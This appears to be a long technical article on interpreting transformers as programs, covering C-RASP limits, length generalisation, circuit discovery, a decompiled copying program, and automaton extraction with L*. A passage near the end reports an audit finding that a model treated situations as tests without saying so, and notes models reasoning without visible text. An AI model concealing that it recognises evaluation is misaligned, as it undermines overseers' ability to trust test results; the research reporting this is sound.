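C-RASP can't express parity, because its rules can compare a count with a fixed number or with another count but can't test whether a count is even. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that this remains true for an extended version of C-RASP whose rules can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one. The extended version can recognise even-length strings of a's, because the position of the last letter shows whether the count is even, but it can't test for an even number of a's when they are scattered among other letters.

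The same paper proves that C-RASP can't express a simple model of the flip-flop language, which represents a one-bit memory. In this model, "a" and "b" store a value and "e" leaves it unchanged, and a string belongs to the language if the last value stored was "b". The string "abee" belongs and "baee" doesn't, even though both contain the same letters. This example shows why lacking an operation for "the most recent" might be a problem, though it isn't a proof, since C-RASP can also count things that depend on order.

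A different argument shows that C-RASP programs cannot copy arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice knows the first $N$ symbols of an input and Bob has to compute what the transformer does at the next $N$ positions. Huang, Yang and colleagues show that if the transformer implements a C-RASP program, Alice only needs to send Bob about $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the transformer but not on $N$. But Bob needs $N$ bits to reproduce an arbitrary string of $N$ zeros and ones, which is more than $C \log N$ when $N$ is large enough.

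*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether the program accepts at least one string. The proof turns equations into programs. For the equation $x^2 + 7 = y^2$, the program accepts only strings whose letter counts solve the equation, such as strings with three x's and four y's (along with some helper letters). The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution, and the resolution of Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations.

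It follows that no algorithm can always tell whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent. Testing can't get around this, because no computable formula gives a string length by which any difference between two programs of a given size must show up. If there were such a formula, one could decide equivalence by trying all strings up to that length. No such formula exists even for programs that, like the bracket program, only have one level of counting inside another.

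More restricted programs do have such a formula. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that with a single level of counting, the required length grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues find a limit for a fragment of C-RASP that matches transformers whose numerical precision is fixed throughout, as on real hardware. But that limit is exponential in the size of the program, so testing every string up to it would usually be impossible in practice. Jiang and colleagues' checker can still settle many cases, because undecidability only rules out a method that works in every case.

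### Short programs and generalisation to longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to inputs longer than any in training if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short program in RASP-L describes how to do it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

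RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations its designers expect to be hard to learn. For example, a program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't divide a position by two.

They wrote short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised well to longer inputs on all four. Models trained to count in sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150. They found no simple program for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers generalised poorly on these tasks. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs at least five tokens longer than those in training.

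A correlation over seven tasks isn't strong evidence, but Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to predict the effect of changing a task. Parity has a short program if the model can write down the running parity, with labels marking each position. With this change, most models trained on lengths above 35 generalised to length 50. Writing out intermediate steps for the most-frequent-symbol task made the required program longer, and generalisation got worse.

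One weakness of the conjecture was that "no simple program" could just mean that nobody had found one. Huang, Yang and colleagues addressed this by using C-RASP, because they could prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. They also proved that an idealised learner is guaranteed to generalise on any task that has one. This learner is given the correct output for every input up to some length and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and has no such guarantee.

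Their experiments with ordinary training agreed with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages that have a program in the extended C-RASP and failed to on the four that provably have none.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an efficient algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because the algorithm takes a finite automaton as input rather than a C-RASP program. One of their examples compares strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings made of "ab" and "aabb". The languages look similar, but transformers generalise well on only one of them.

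Experiments tested the theory on 125 languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. As strings got longer, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly on the others. For each language, the main results come from the best of several successful training runs, in a configuration chosen for its accuracy on the longest strings. They therefore show that training can find a solution that generalises, but not that it usually does. Selecting the best runs makes the failures more convincing, since even those runs failed.

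*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a short RASP program for a task isn't necessarily easy to learn. Generalisation also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for copying, parity and addition in a version of RASP-L with loops, and reports that transformers that repeat their layers generalise better.

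Zhou and colleagues use their conjecture to predict behaviour and don't claim that the trained weights implement the program. However, when Huang and colleagues decompiled small transformers, they often recovered short programs from models that generalised but not from models that didn't. If this pattern holds more widely, generalisation to longer inputs is a useful sign that a network is worth trying to describe with a program.

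### Compositional programs and learned libraries

RASP and C-RASP programs are compositional. They combine simple named operations, and the meanings of those operations determine the meaning of the whole program. For example, Weiss and colleagues' program for strings with two kinds of bracket defines a function, `pair_balance`, that subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones. The program applies this function first to round brackets and then to curly ones. A reader who understands `pair_balance` understands both uses and can easily see how to add a third kind of bracket. A table of inputs and outputs could match the same network on every string it lists, but it wouldn't help a reader predict the network's output for any other string.

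Named operations also make programs shorter, which makes them easier to find. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that invents such operations for itself. Given a set of related tasks, it repeats three phases:

1. Search for programs that solve the tasks, using the current library of operations.
2. Look for fragments that many of the solutions share, and add a fragment to the library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
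3. Train a neural network to guess which operations a new task will need, using both solved tasks and made-up ones.

The second phase has to recognise fragments that do the same thing but look different, so the system also considers many equivalent rewrites of each solution.

On 109 tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned operations such as "keep the items that pass a test", then "find the maximum", then "find the $n$th largest item". With these, it could sort a list by taking the largest item, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and the authors estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years. A larger library gives the search more options at each step, so DreamCoder uses a neural network to rule most of them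 out.

Some people interested in automating interpretability have proposed applying library learning to trained networks. They would isolate a circuit, search for a matching program in a small hand-made language, and let a system like DreamCoder extend the language as it solves more cases. People might then have to guess less in advance about which operations a network uses. But library learning needs many solved examples with something in common, and one small network that does one task provides few. The heads of a large language model might be a better source. Another problem is that the system would add operations to the library because they make the programs shorter, and these may not be the operations the networks compute.

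### General-purpose Python

The obvious alternative to a specialised language is Python, which many people can already read and which has few limits on what it can express. This freedom makes Python programs hard to verify. For example, a C-RASP program always finishes because it evaluates a fixed list of rules at each position, whereas a Python program can loop forever, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will. Tools can still prove things about some Python programs, especially simple ones, but they can't do so for every program the full language allows.

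The length of a Python program is also a poor guide to how easily a transformer can learn the same task. Parity takes one short line, `s.count("1") % 2`, yet ordinary transformers don't generalise to longer strings on it. A search that prefers short Python programs might therefore choose this line to describe a network that computes parity correctly only on short strings. One compromise is to keep Python's syntax and restrict the operations, as Zhou and colleagues did when they wrote RASP as a small set of Python functions.

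## How a program differs from a circuit

Anyone can run a RASP or Python program on a string its author never tried. Circuits often come from the same experiments as programs, but a circuit leaves more for the reader to work out.

### How researchers find circuits

To find a circuit, researchers first draw the network as a graph. For example, Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to copy strings in which no symbol occurs twice. It has two layers with one attention head each. Every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so each component can receive input from every component before it. A head uses its input to compute queries, keys and values, and each use counts as a separate connection. This gives the model 32 connections, including those from the token and position embeddings and those to the output.

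The next step is to cut a connection and see what changes. Cutting it means replacing its signal with something uninformative, such as zeros, an average over many inputs, or the signal from a different prompt. For example, one circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the model stops favouring "Mary" when a connection's signal is replaced with one from a sentence with other names, that connection probably carries information about the names.

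Testing connections one at a time is slow, and it can miss connections that back each other up, because cutting either one alone changes nothing. Huang and colleagues use a method that tests all of them together. Each connection $e$ has a gate $\alpha_e$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the real signal $A(x)$ with a constant $a^*$ that doesn't depend on the input:

$$\alpha_e\, A(x) + (1-\alpha_e)\, a^*$$

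Training then adjusts the constants, along with each connection's probability $\theta_e$ of staying in the circuit, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(M(X)\,\|\,M'(X))\big] + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e$$

$M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the pruned one. The first term, the KL divergence, measures how much their output probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. The sum is the expected number of connections kept, so $\lambda$ sets the penalty per connection. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

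The program that Huang and colleagues eventually extracted from the copying model needs only seven of the 32 connections. The layer-1 head computes its queries and keys from positions and its values from tokens. The layer-2 head computes its queries and values from tokens and its keys from the layer-1 head's output. The last connection runs from the layer-2 head to the output, and neither MLP is needed.

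A small circuit can still be meaningless. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting weights from a randomly initialised network, without training any of them, can produce a subnetwork that performs a task. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods, even ones that intervene on the network, can give plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. One such test would be to prune an untrained network in the same way and see whether it gives an equally small circuit.

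### Copying a string

The copying model's input is a start marker, then the string, then a marker that tells it to begin copying. It must then produce the string again, one symbol at a time, followed by an end marker. In the notation of the RASP program for reversing a string, and with the markers renamed START, COPY and END, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted is essentially this:

```
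1. previous = select(pos, pos - 1, ==)
2. a1 = aggregate(previous, token)
3. match = select(a1, START if token == COPY else token, ==)
4. a2 = aggregate(match, token)
5. symbol_scores = project(a2)
6. end_score = project(END)
7. prediction = softmax(symbol_scores + end_score)
```

In each `select`, the first value belongs to the position that might be read from and the second to the position that is reading. `project` turns a value into scores for the next token. Lines 1 and 2 store the preceding token at every position. Lines 3 and 4 find the position whose preceding token equals the current token, and fetch the token at that position. If the current token is COPY, they look for START instead. Line 5 gives a high score to the symbol line 4 fetched, ignoring markers. Line 6 gives END a score that wins only when line 5 gives no symbol a high score.

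On the string "cat", the program runs as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | START | c | a | t | COPY | c | a | t |
| `a1`: token just before | START | START | c | a | t | COPY | c | a |
| Position that line 3 finds | | | | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `a2`: token fetched | | | | | c | a | t | COPY |
| **Prediction** | | | | | c | a | t | END |

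At position 6, for example, the current token is "c". The position whose previous token is "c" is position 3, which holds "a", so the program predicts "a". At position 8 it fetches a marker, which line 5 ignores, and END wins. (Position 1 has nothing before it and can only read itself, so at position 5 it matches as well as position 2. This doesn't matter, because it holds a marker too.)

The program also shows why the task forbids repeated symbols. In "cacti", one "c" comes before "a" and the other before "t". After copying the first "c", the program would fetch an equal mixture of "a" and "t", which doesn't determine which letter to copy next.

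A circuit for the same task depends on how the researchers draw it. Suppose they include a separate copy of each component for every position. On three-symbol strings, the layer-2 head at position 5 must read from position 2, position 6 from position 3, and so on. On four-symbol strings, position 6 must read from position 2 instead. In a circuit that covers many lengths, the token to copy could be almost anywhere, so the graph links the output to every position, as Huang and colleagues point out. Most of these links do nothing on any one string, and the graph doesn't show how the model picks the right one.

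A circuit for strings of a single length avoids the clutter but is ambiguous. On three-symbol strings, the head always reads from three positions back, so the graph fits the rule "copy the token three places back" just as well as the rule in the program. An input that breaks the pattern can distinguish the two rules. Suppose the input is "cat", the COPY marker, and then "a" rather than "c". The extracted program predicts "t", because "t" comes after "a" in the string, but the fixed-distance rule predicts "a".

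Researchers can also leave positions out of a circuit, as in the graph with seven connections, which applies to strings of any length. But that graph shows only that the layer-2 head compares tokens with the output of the layer-1 head, not what the comparison is. A head that matched each letter with the next letter of the alphabet would have the same graph. So a circuit that covers all lengths may leave out the rule itself.

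### Coverage, access and failure

Researchers usually look for a circuit on prompts that share a template, such as the sentences about Mary and John. The circuit may not explain how the model handles the same names in a sentence with a different form, and Huang and colleagues say that extending circuits beyond one template is difficult. Their copying program gives an answer for every string, although they checked it against the model only on random strings of length up to 150.

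Programs also depend less on the particular network. A circuit refers to particular heads and layers, so it can't describe a network that lacks them, whereas a program can describe any network that behaves the same way, even a recurrent one. Copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point gave the same program for finding the most frequent character, but they don't always do so. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of the copying model and decompiled seven of them, which gave three different graphs and three different programs. On four of their eight algorithmic tasks, there were fewer distinct programs than distinct graphs. On sorting, all ten copies had the same graph but gave two programs.

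Finding a circuit requires access to the network's internals, because researchers have to change signals in the middle of a computation. That rules out models available only through a text interface. Huang and colleagues needed the weights too, but other methods infer programs from a model's answers to queries alone. However, researchers can't tell from answers alone that the model follows the program's steps.

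Circuits and programs also fail in different ways. A search for a circuit always finds one, since the whole network is trivially a circuit for its own behaviour, but the result may be too big to be useful. This happened with most of the models that Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile. Even with the original layer normalisation, these models had to keep a large share of their connections to agree with the full model on 90% of inputs. A program can be short and still be wrong, which can be proved by finding a single string on which it disagrees with the model.

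By that standard, the copying program describes the model only approximately. It copied essentially all the test strings correctly but agreed with the model on only 94% of them. Since each string has just one correct copy, the model must have been wrong on nearly all of the other 6%. The program is tidy partly because the last stage of simplification replaces learned matrices with clean ones from a library. That stage raised the pruned program's copying accuracy from 93% to essentially 100%, but its agreement with the model rose only from 92% to 94%.

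Researchers run a circuit by running the network itself with the connections outside the circuit replaced by constants. A program runs without the network, and researchers can prove things about it. For example, the copying program is correct at every length if its comparisons are exact, because each symbol occurs once in the original string and so has exactly one successor. This proof applies to the network on long strings only if the network implements the program.

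Software could prove some of these properties automatically. Huang and colleagues show that a restricted part of their RASP dialect, with rounded arithmetic, expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP, whose programs existing tools can check. The restriction excludes programs that refer to positions, as line 1 of the copying program does.

### Pruning programs and reading circuits

Researchers often use circuit methods to get a program. An exact translation of a transformer into RASP has separate lines for each path that information can take through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. One connection in the circuit graph can be part of many paths, so cutting it removes many lines at once. Huang and colleagues therefore prune connections first, then individual paths and comparisons.

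People have also turned circuits into algorithms by hand. The copying program does the job of an induction head, a mechanism that researchers at Anthropic had already described in words. In Quanta Magazine's account (2022), a layer-1 head labels each word with information about the word before it, and a layer-2 head uses the labels to find the word to copy. Lines 1 to 4 of the program follow the same procedure.

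Huang and colleagues' main advance is that their procedure found this rule automatically. But their library already included "the position just before" and "the token that equals this one", which are most of the rule's pieces. Across the programs they published, library operations replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. The rest remained as matrices or learned functions, which a person still had to interpret. Many of these are fairly easy to read because their rows and columns stand for tokens or positions.

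### Is this program synthesis under another name?

A critic of circuit research argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability is a form of program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages. The critic divided the work into proposing a hypothesis about what a network does and testing it. Testing may be fairly tractable, because researchers can intervene on the network and check whether the hypothesis holds. Proposing a good hypothesis is the bottleneck. Deriving one from the network's inputs and outputs amounts to synthesis or induction, while deriving one from its structure is closer to translation, with the weights as the source language.

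Research on synthesis and translation gives reasons for pessimism, because both are hard even when the languages involved are designed for people to read. The critic argued that circuit research had avoided the bottleneck by choosing tasks that a person could easily write a program for. The harmful behaviours that matter in advanced AI systems probably won't have such simple explanations, so researchers need a way to propose hypotheses automatically. The critic added that methods for turning networks into decision trees or small programs already existed but hadn't scaled well either.

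Others who work on AI safety disputed parts of this. One reply was that interpretability might require program synthesis, but this was far from obvious, and calling the field a reinvention of synthesis was much too strong. Another was that toy problems have often led to theories that later helped with real ones. The critic agreed in general, but answered that synthesis research suggests toy problems are fundamentally easier than real ones, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering. A further reply was that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself.

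The critic regarded pruning as network compression and doubted that it was a good source of hypotheses, citing random networks that perform a task after parts of them are deleted. When questioned, the critic conceded that such a subnetwork might generalise, but objected that it may do something in isolation that it doesn't do as part of the full network.

Later work partly supports both sides. The copying program came from toy research and involved much less human guessing than earlier circuits did, which supports the defenders of toy problems. But a person could still program the tasks in a few lines. The pessimism about translation now seems less justified, because language models have become far better at writing and translating code since 2023. That improvement may not help with weights, which are much harder to read than any programming language.

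The critic also set two challenges, one using an image classifier trained on handwritten digits and the other a one-layer transformer. In each, a program had labeled the training data, and the task was to recover that program from the trained network. This is a good test because the people attempting it can't pick a task whose answer they already expect. However, it rewards finding the program that made the labels, and the network might have learned something slightly different.

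### Changing priorities in 2025 and 2026

Large AI companies have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main focus and turned to solving safety problems directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by splitting the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its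 reasoning, so people may soon learn less from reading what models write. The team also has to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted.

Some newer methods produce descriptions in words instead of circuits or programs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped to reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Such a description can be very useful to an auditor, but it concerns one activation on one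 input and isn't a procedure that someone could run on other inputs.

Some researchers remain optimistic about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related findings from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. One is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised its loss (prediction error) by only 2.9%. If these results hold up, circuits in large models could be smaller and easier to label than many researchers expected. Turning the labelled parts into a program would still require working out what they compute together.

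## Learning rules from queries, examples and counterexamples

Other methods infer a program from a network's answers, without anyone first labelling the network's parts. They choose input strings, run the target model on them and look for a simple rule that gives the same answers. The best-known methods produce finite automata. These can't count without limit as RASP programs can, but they have a learning algorithm with precise guarantees.

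### Finite automata and Moore machines

Formally, a deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states and a transition function

$$\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$$

which gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it ends in one of the states in $F$.

For example, an automaton for strings that contain only ones needs two states. It starts in an accepting state and stays there as long as it reads 1. A 0 moves it to a rejecting state that it never leaves, called a garbage state.

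A Moore machine is slightly more general than a finite automaton. It replaces the set of accepting states with an output function $\gamma: Q \to \Gamma$, which gives each state a label from a finite set $\Gamma$. A finite automaton is a Moore machine with only two labels, "accept" and "reject".

The extra labels are useful because researchers train transformers on formal languages in several ways. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that many of these training tasks amount to imitating a Moore machine. Their language $D_1$ contains strings such as 01 and 0101, in which each 0 opens a bracket and the next 1 closes it. Its machine has three states, and two of the tasks label them like this:

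| State | Strings that lead there | Does the string belong? | What may come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open bracket | empty string, 01, 0101 | yes | 0, or the end |
| One open bracket | 0, 010 | no | 1 |
| Garbage | 1, 00, 0110 | no | nothing |

In a third task, state prediction, the label is the state itself. These labels give the most information about the machine, because no two states share a label.

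A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it has a fixed amount of memory. No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings with more a's than b's, because it would need a different state for every possible difference between the two counts. The guarantees below therefore apply only to regular languages, the ones that finite automata can recognise.

### Learning an automaton with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms a proposed automaton or returns a counterexample.

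L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string read so far, each column stands for a possible continuation, and each cell records whether the teacher accepts the two joined together. If two rows differ in any column, their strings must lead to different states. L* treats strings with identical rows as the same state until a new column shows a difference.

The rows come in two groups. Each distinct row in the upper group becomes a state of the automaton. The lower group contains the upper strings extended by one symbol and shows where each transition leads.

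For the language of ones only, the upper group starts with just the empty string, ε, which is also the only column. The lower group contains 0 and 1. The teacher accepts ε and 1 but rejects 0. The row for 0 therefore matches nothing in the upper group, so the automaton would have a transition to a state that doesn't exist. (The term for this is that the table is not closed.) L* moves 0 to the upper group and queries its extensions:

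| Group | String read so far | Followed by ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | accept |
| Upper | 0 | reject |
| Lower | 1 | accept |
| Lower | 00 | reject |
| Lower | 01 | reject |

Now every lower row matches an upper one. The automaton has two states, one for ε and one for 0. From the first state, a 1 leads back to the first and a 0 leads to the second. From the second state, both symbols lead back to the second. This automaton is correct, and learning it took five membership queries.

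Suppose instead that the teacher is a network that has learnt the rule badly, and accepts only the empty string and "1". It answers all five queries in the same way, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time the teacher should return a counterexample, such as "11", and L* adds it and its prefixes to the upper group. The rows for ε and 1 still look the same, but adding another 1 gives an accepted string in one case and a rejected string in the other. The table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding the continuation "1" as a column:

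| String read so far | Followed by ε | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept |
| 1 | accept | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | reject |

There are now three different rows, so the new automaton has three states. In general, the automaton for a network that accepts up to $n$ ones needs $n+2$ states. If the cut-off is at 32 ones, the exact automaton has 34 states, even though the behaviour is easy to describe in words. A large automaton may therefore only mean that the network follows a simple rule up to some length.

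Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, used computer-checked proofs to establish which of L\*'s guarantees depend on which properties of the teacher. If the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L\* finishes, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. For the automaton to be correct, the teacher must also never confirm a wrong proposal.

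Running a trained network on a string easily shows whether the string is a genuine counterexample to a proposed automaton, but it can't reliably confirm that the whole automaton is correct. An extracted automaton can therefore be too simple, because it merges states that the network treats differently, but it can't be needlessly complicated.

Choosing queries also makes learning much faster. As Adriaensen and Maene note, finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, whereas L* takes time polynomial in the number of states.

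### A neural network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), who later designed RASP, were apparently the first to use L* on a trained network, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The teacher was a recurrent network, so answering a membership query only required running it. For equivalence queries, they could have compared the network with the automaton on random strings, but finding a difference this way can take a long time when the two nearly agree.

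The method divides the space of state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. It explores both automata together, starting with the shortest strings, and uses the network to settle any conflict between them.

For the language of strings containing only ones, the method starts with a single region, so "1" and "0" both fall into it, but the L* automaton puts them in different states. If the network accepts "1" and rejects "0", the region was too coarse, and a small classifier splits it in two. If the network accepts both strings or rejects both, the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, and that string is a counterexample. When two states can be told apart only after further symbols, the method appends those symbols to both strings before running the network.

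The check ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't guarantee that either automaton matches the network, since both could be wrong about the same long string. But any counterexample the method finds is certain to be real. It found short strings that some networks misclassified, even though those networks had scored 100% on training and test data.

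### Extracting Moore machines from transformers

A transformer has no state vector that it updates after each symbol, so Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the output layer instead. The output depends on these activations through one simple final step, just as it depends on the state in a recurrent network.

However, the analogy is only partial, because a transformer doesn't compute each of these vectors from the one before. An arrow in the extracted machine describes how the vector changes when the string gets one symbol longer, but the transformer may not carry out any such step. The machine is therefore evidence about behaviour more than about mechanism.

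Their models had one layer, four attention heads and a residual stream of 16 dimensions. Each was trained on 10,000 strings of length 32. The test set had 1,000 strings of length 100, so good results required generalising to strings about three times as long. They trained three models per language, with different random seeds, and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. They also gave L* every string of length three as a starting example, because otherwise it sometimes stopped too early with a one-state machine.

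Two of the languages are "grids", in which 0 and 1 are steps in opposite directions along a row of two or three squares, and a step into a wall does nothing. These are the results for models that learnt to predict the state, averaged over the three seeds:

| Language | Accuracy on the last ten positions | Average length before a mistake | Runs that recovered the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
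| Ones only | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with a 1 | 65.0% | 59.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Grid of two squares | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid of three squares | 95.0% | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 17.1 | 2 of 3 |

(The maximum length is 101 because the models also make a prediction at the start marker.)

The extraction recovered the exact target machine in 19 of 21 runs and took at most 0.3 seconds each time. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that it finds the right machine whenever the transformer has learnt the language. The results support this.

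The converse doesn't hold, as parity shows. The parity models were right for about 17 symbols on average, and did no better than guessing near the end of long strings. In two of three runs, the method still returned a perfect two-state parity machine. Averaged over the runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 49.6% of the last ten positions. The third run timed out with a large machine that fit slightly better.

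The likely reason is that the search started with short strings, on which the models were right, and stopped before it reached a length at which they failed. Counterexamples were common enough that testing a few random strings of length 100 would almost certainly have found one. This suggests using both kinds of search, since exploring from the start state is better at finding short, unusual counterexamples, and random sampling is better at finding long, common ones.

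The brackets with depth 2 are a milder case of the same problem. All three runs recovered the target machine, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. So the recovered machine, which describes the language exactly, is only an approximate description of the transformers.

### When the model has learnt a different language

Some researchers train models only on strings that belong to the language, much as language models train only on real text. When Adriaensen and Maene did this, the models usually failed on languages with a garbage state. Once a string enters a garbage state, nothing added to it can make it acceptable, so the training strings never passed through one and the models had no examples of what to do there.

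On the ones-only task, the transformers got 0% right on the last ten positions of the test strings, but the extracted machines predicted the transformers' answers with 100% accuracy. These machines were the target machine without its garbage state, so they had only one state and had to give the same answer to every string. For strings that start with a 1, the transformers got 41.7% right, and the machines again predicted the transformers' answers with 100% accuracy.

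This is probably the best evidence that the method describes the model rather than the task, because nobody would have guessed the one-state machine from the task, and it explains the failure. The method did worse on brackets with depth 2, where all three extractions timed out.

*Sequence accuracy*, a common measure, can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model has to predict which symbols may come next and whether the string may end. The model counts as accepting a string if it predicts that every symbol in it is allowed and that the string can end after the last one. If it predicts that any symbol in the string is not allowed, it counts as rejecting the string, and its later predictions make no difference.

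Adriaensen and Maene use this to argue that a model can get a perfect score after learning the wrong language. For example, a model tested on the depth-1 brackets might behave like the grid of two squares, with one square for "no open bracket" and the other for "one open bracket". Given the string 101, the model starts in the first square, where it correctly predicts that only a 0 or the end may come next. The first symbol is a 1, so the measure correctly counts the string as rejected.

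But the model has no garbage state. On the string 101, it treats the first 1 as a step into the wall and stays in the first square, then moves to the second on the 0 and returns to the first on the last 1. There it predicts that the string may end, as if 101 were balanced. Every such mistake comes after the first forbidden symbol, where sequence accuracy ignores it. This argument is about how the measure works, and they did not report a trained model with a perfect score of this kind.

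### Going through a recurrent network

At about the same time, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, extracted an automaton from a transformer indirectly. They considered transformers to have no real state, so they first trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted the automaton from that network with the method of Weiss and colleagues. The recurrent network had to match both the transformer's answers and the vector from which the transformer computes them.

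They tried this on BERT models trained on 16 regular languages. BERT is an older type of transformer that reads a whole string at once. For eight of the languages, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every string in the data. It agreed less often when the transformer had not learnt the language. For binary numbers divisible by 3, the transformer was right 47.8% of the time, and the automaton agreed with it on 69.1% of strings.

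Requiring a match on the internal vector raised agreement between the automaton and the transformer from 51.0% to 76.0% on one difficult language.

The result for parity is puzzling. The transformer was right on 50.1% of strings, and the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. Yet the automaton, which came from the recurrent network, agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. Perhaps the transformer and the automaton both gave nearly every string the same answer, in which case their high agreement means very little.

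For languages that the transformers learnt poorly, the extracted automata had around 30 states, although the correct ones usually have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers memorised patterns instead of learning the rule. They may be right, but the cut-off at 32 ones shows that an automaton also needs many states to describe a model that follows a simple rule only up to some length. The recurrent network's mistakes could add more states.

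Adriaensen and Maene object that the states of such an automaton correspond to the recurrent network's internal states, not the transformer's. They consider the intermediate network redundant, because the transformer's own activations can serve as states. Their objection seems right, at least for the small models they tested. The extra network can introduce errors, and it's hard to tell afterwards which network an error came from.

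### Searching for C-RASP programs

Automata are a poor fit for models that count. If a transformer compares the number of a's with the number of b's, the automaton for it would keep growing as L* received longer counterexamples. C-RASP, the counting language for transformers, expresses the same rule in one comparison. But C-RASP has no algorithm like L*, so finding a program requires a search.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* describes such a search. The input is a set of strings labelled "accept" or "reject". The user also sets how many Boolean rules and counting rules the program may have and the largest constant it may use, so there are finitely many possible programs.

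The search starts with some program and repeatedly changes one of its rules. A change, or mutation, may replace the whole right-hand side of the rule, or only a detail, such as turning "and" into "or", adding a "not", or changing ≤ to <. The search then compares the scores of the old and new programs, where lower is better:

$$E(P) = 1000 \cdot \text{errors} + 200 \cdot \text{unused rules} + 100 \cdot \text{size}$$

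The errors are the labelled strings the program gets wrong, and the size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, roughly one for each operator, name or constant.

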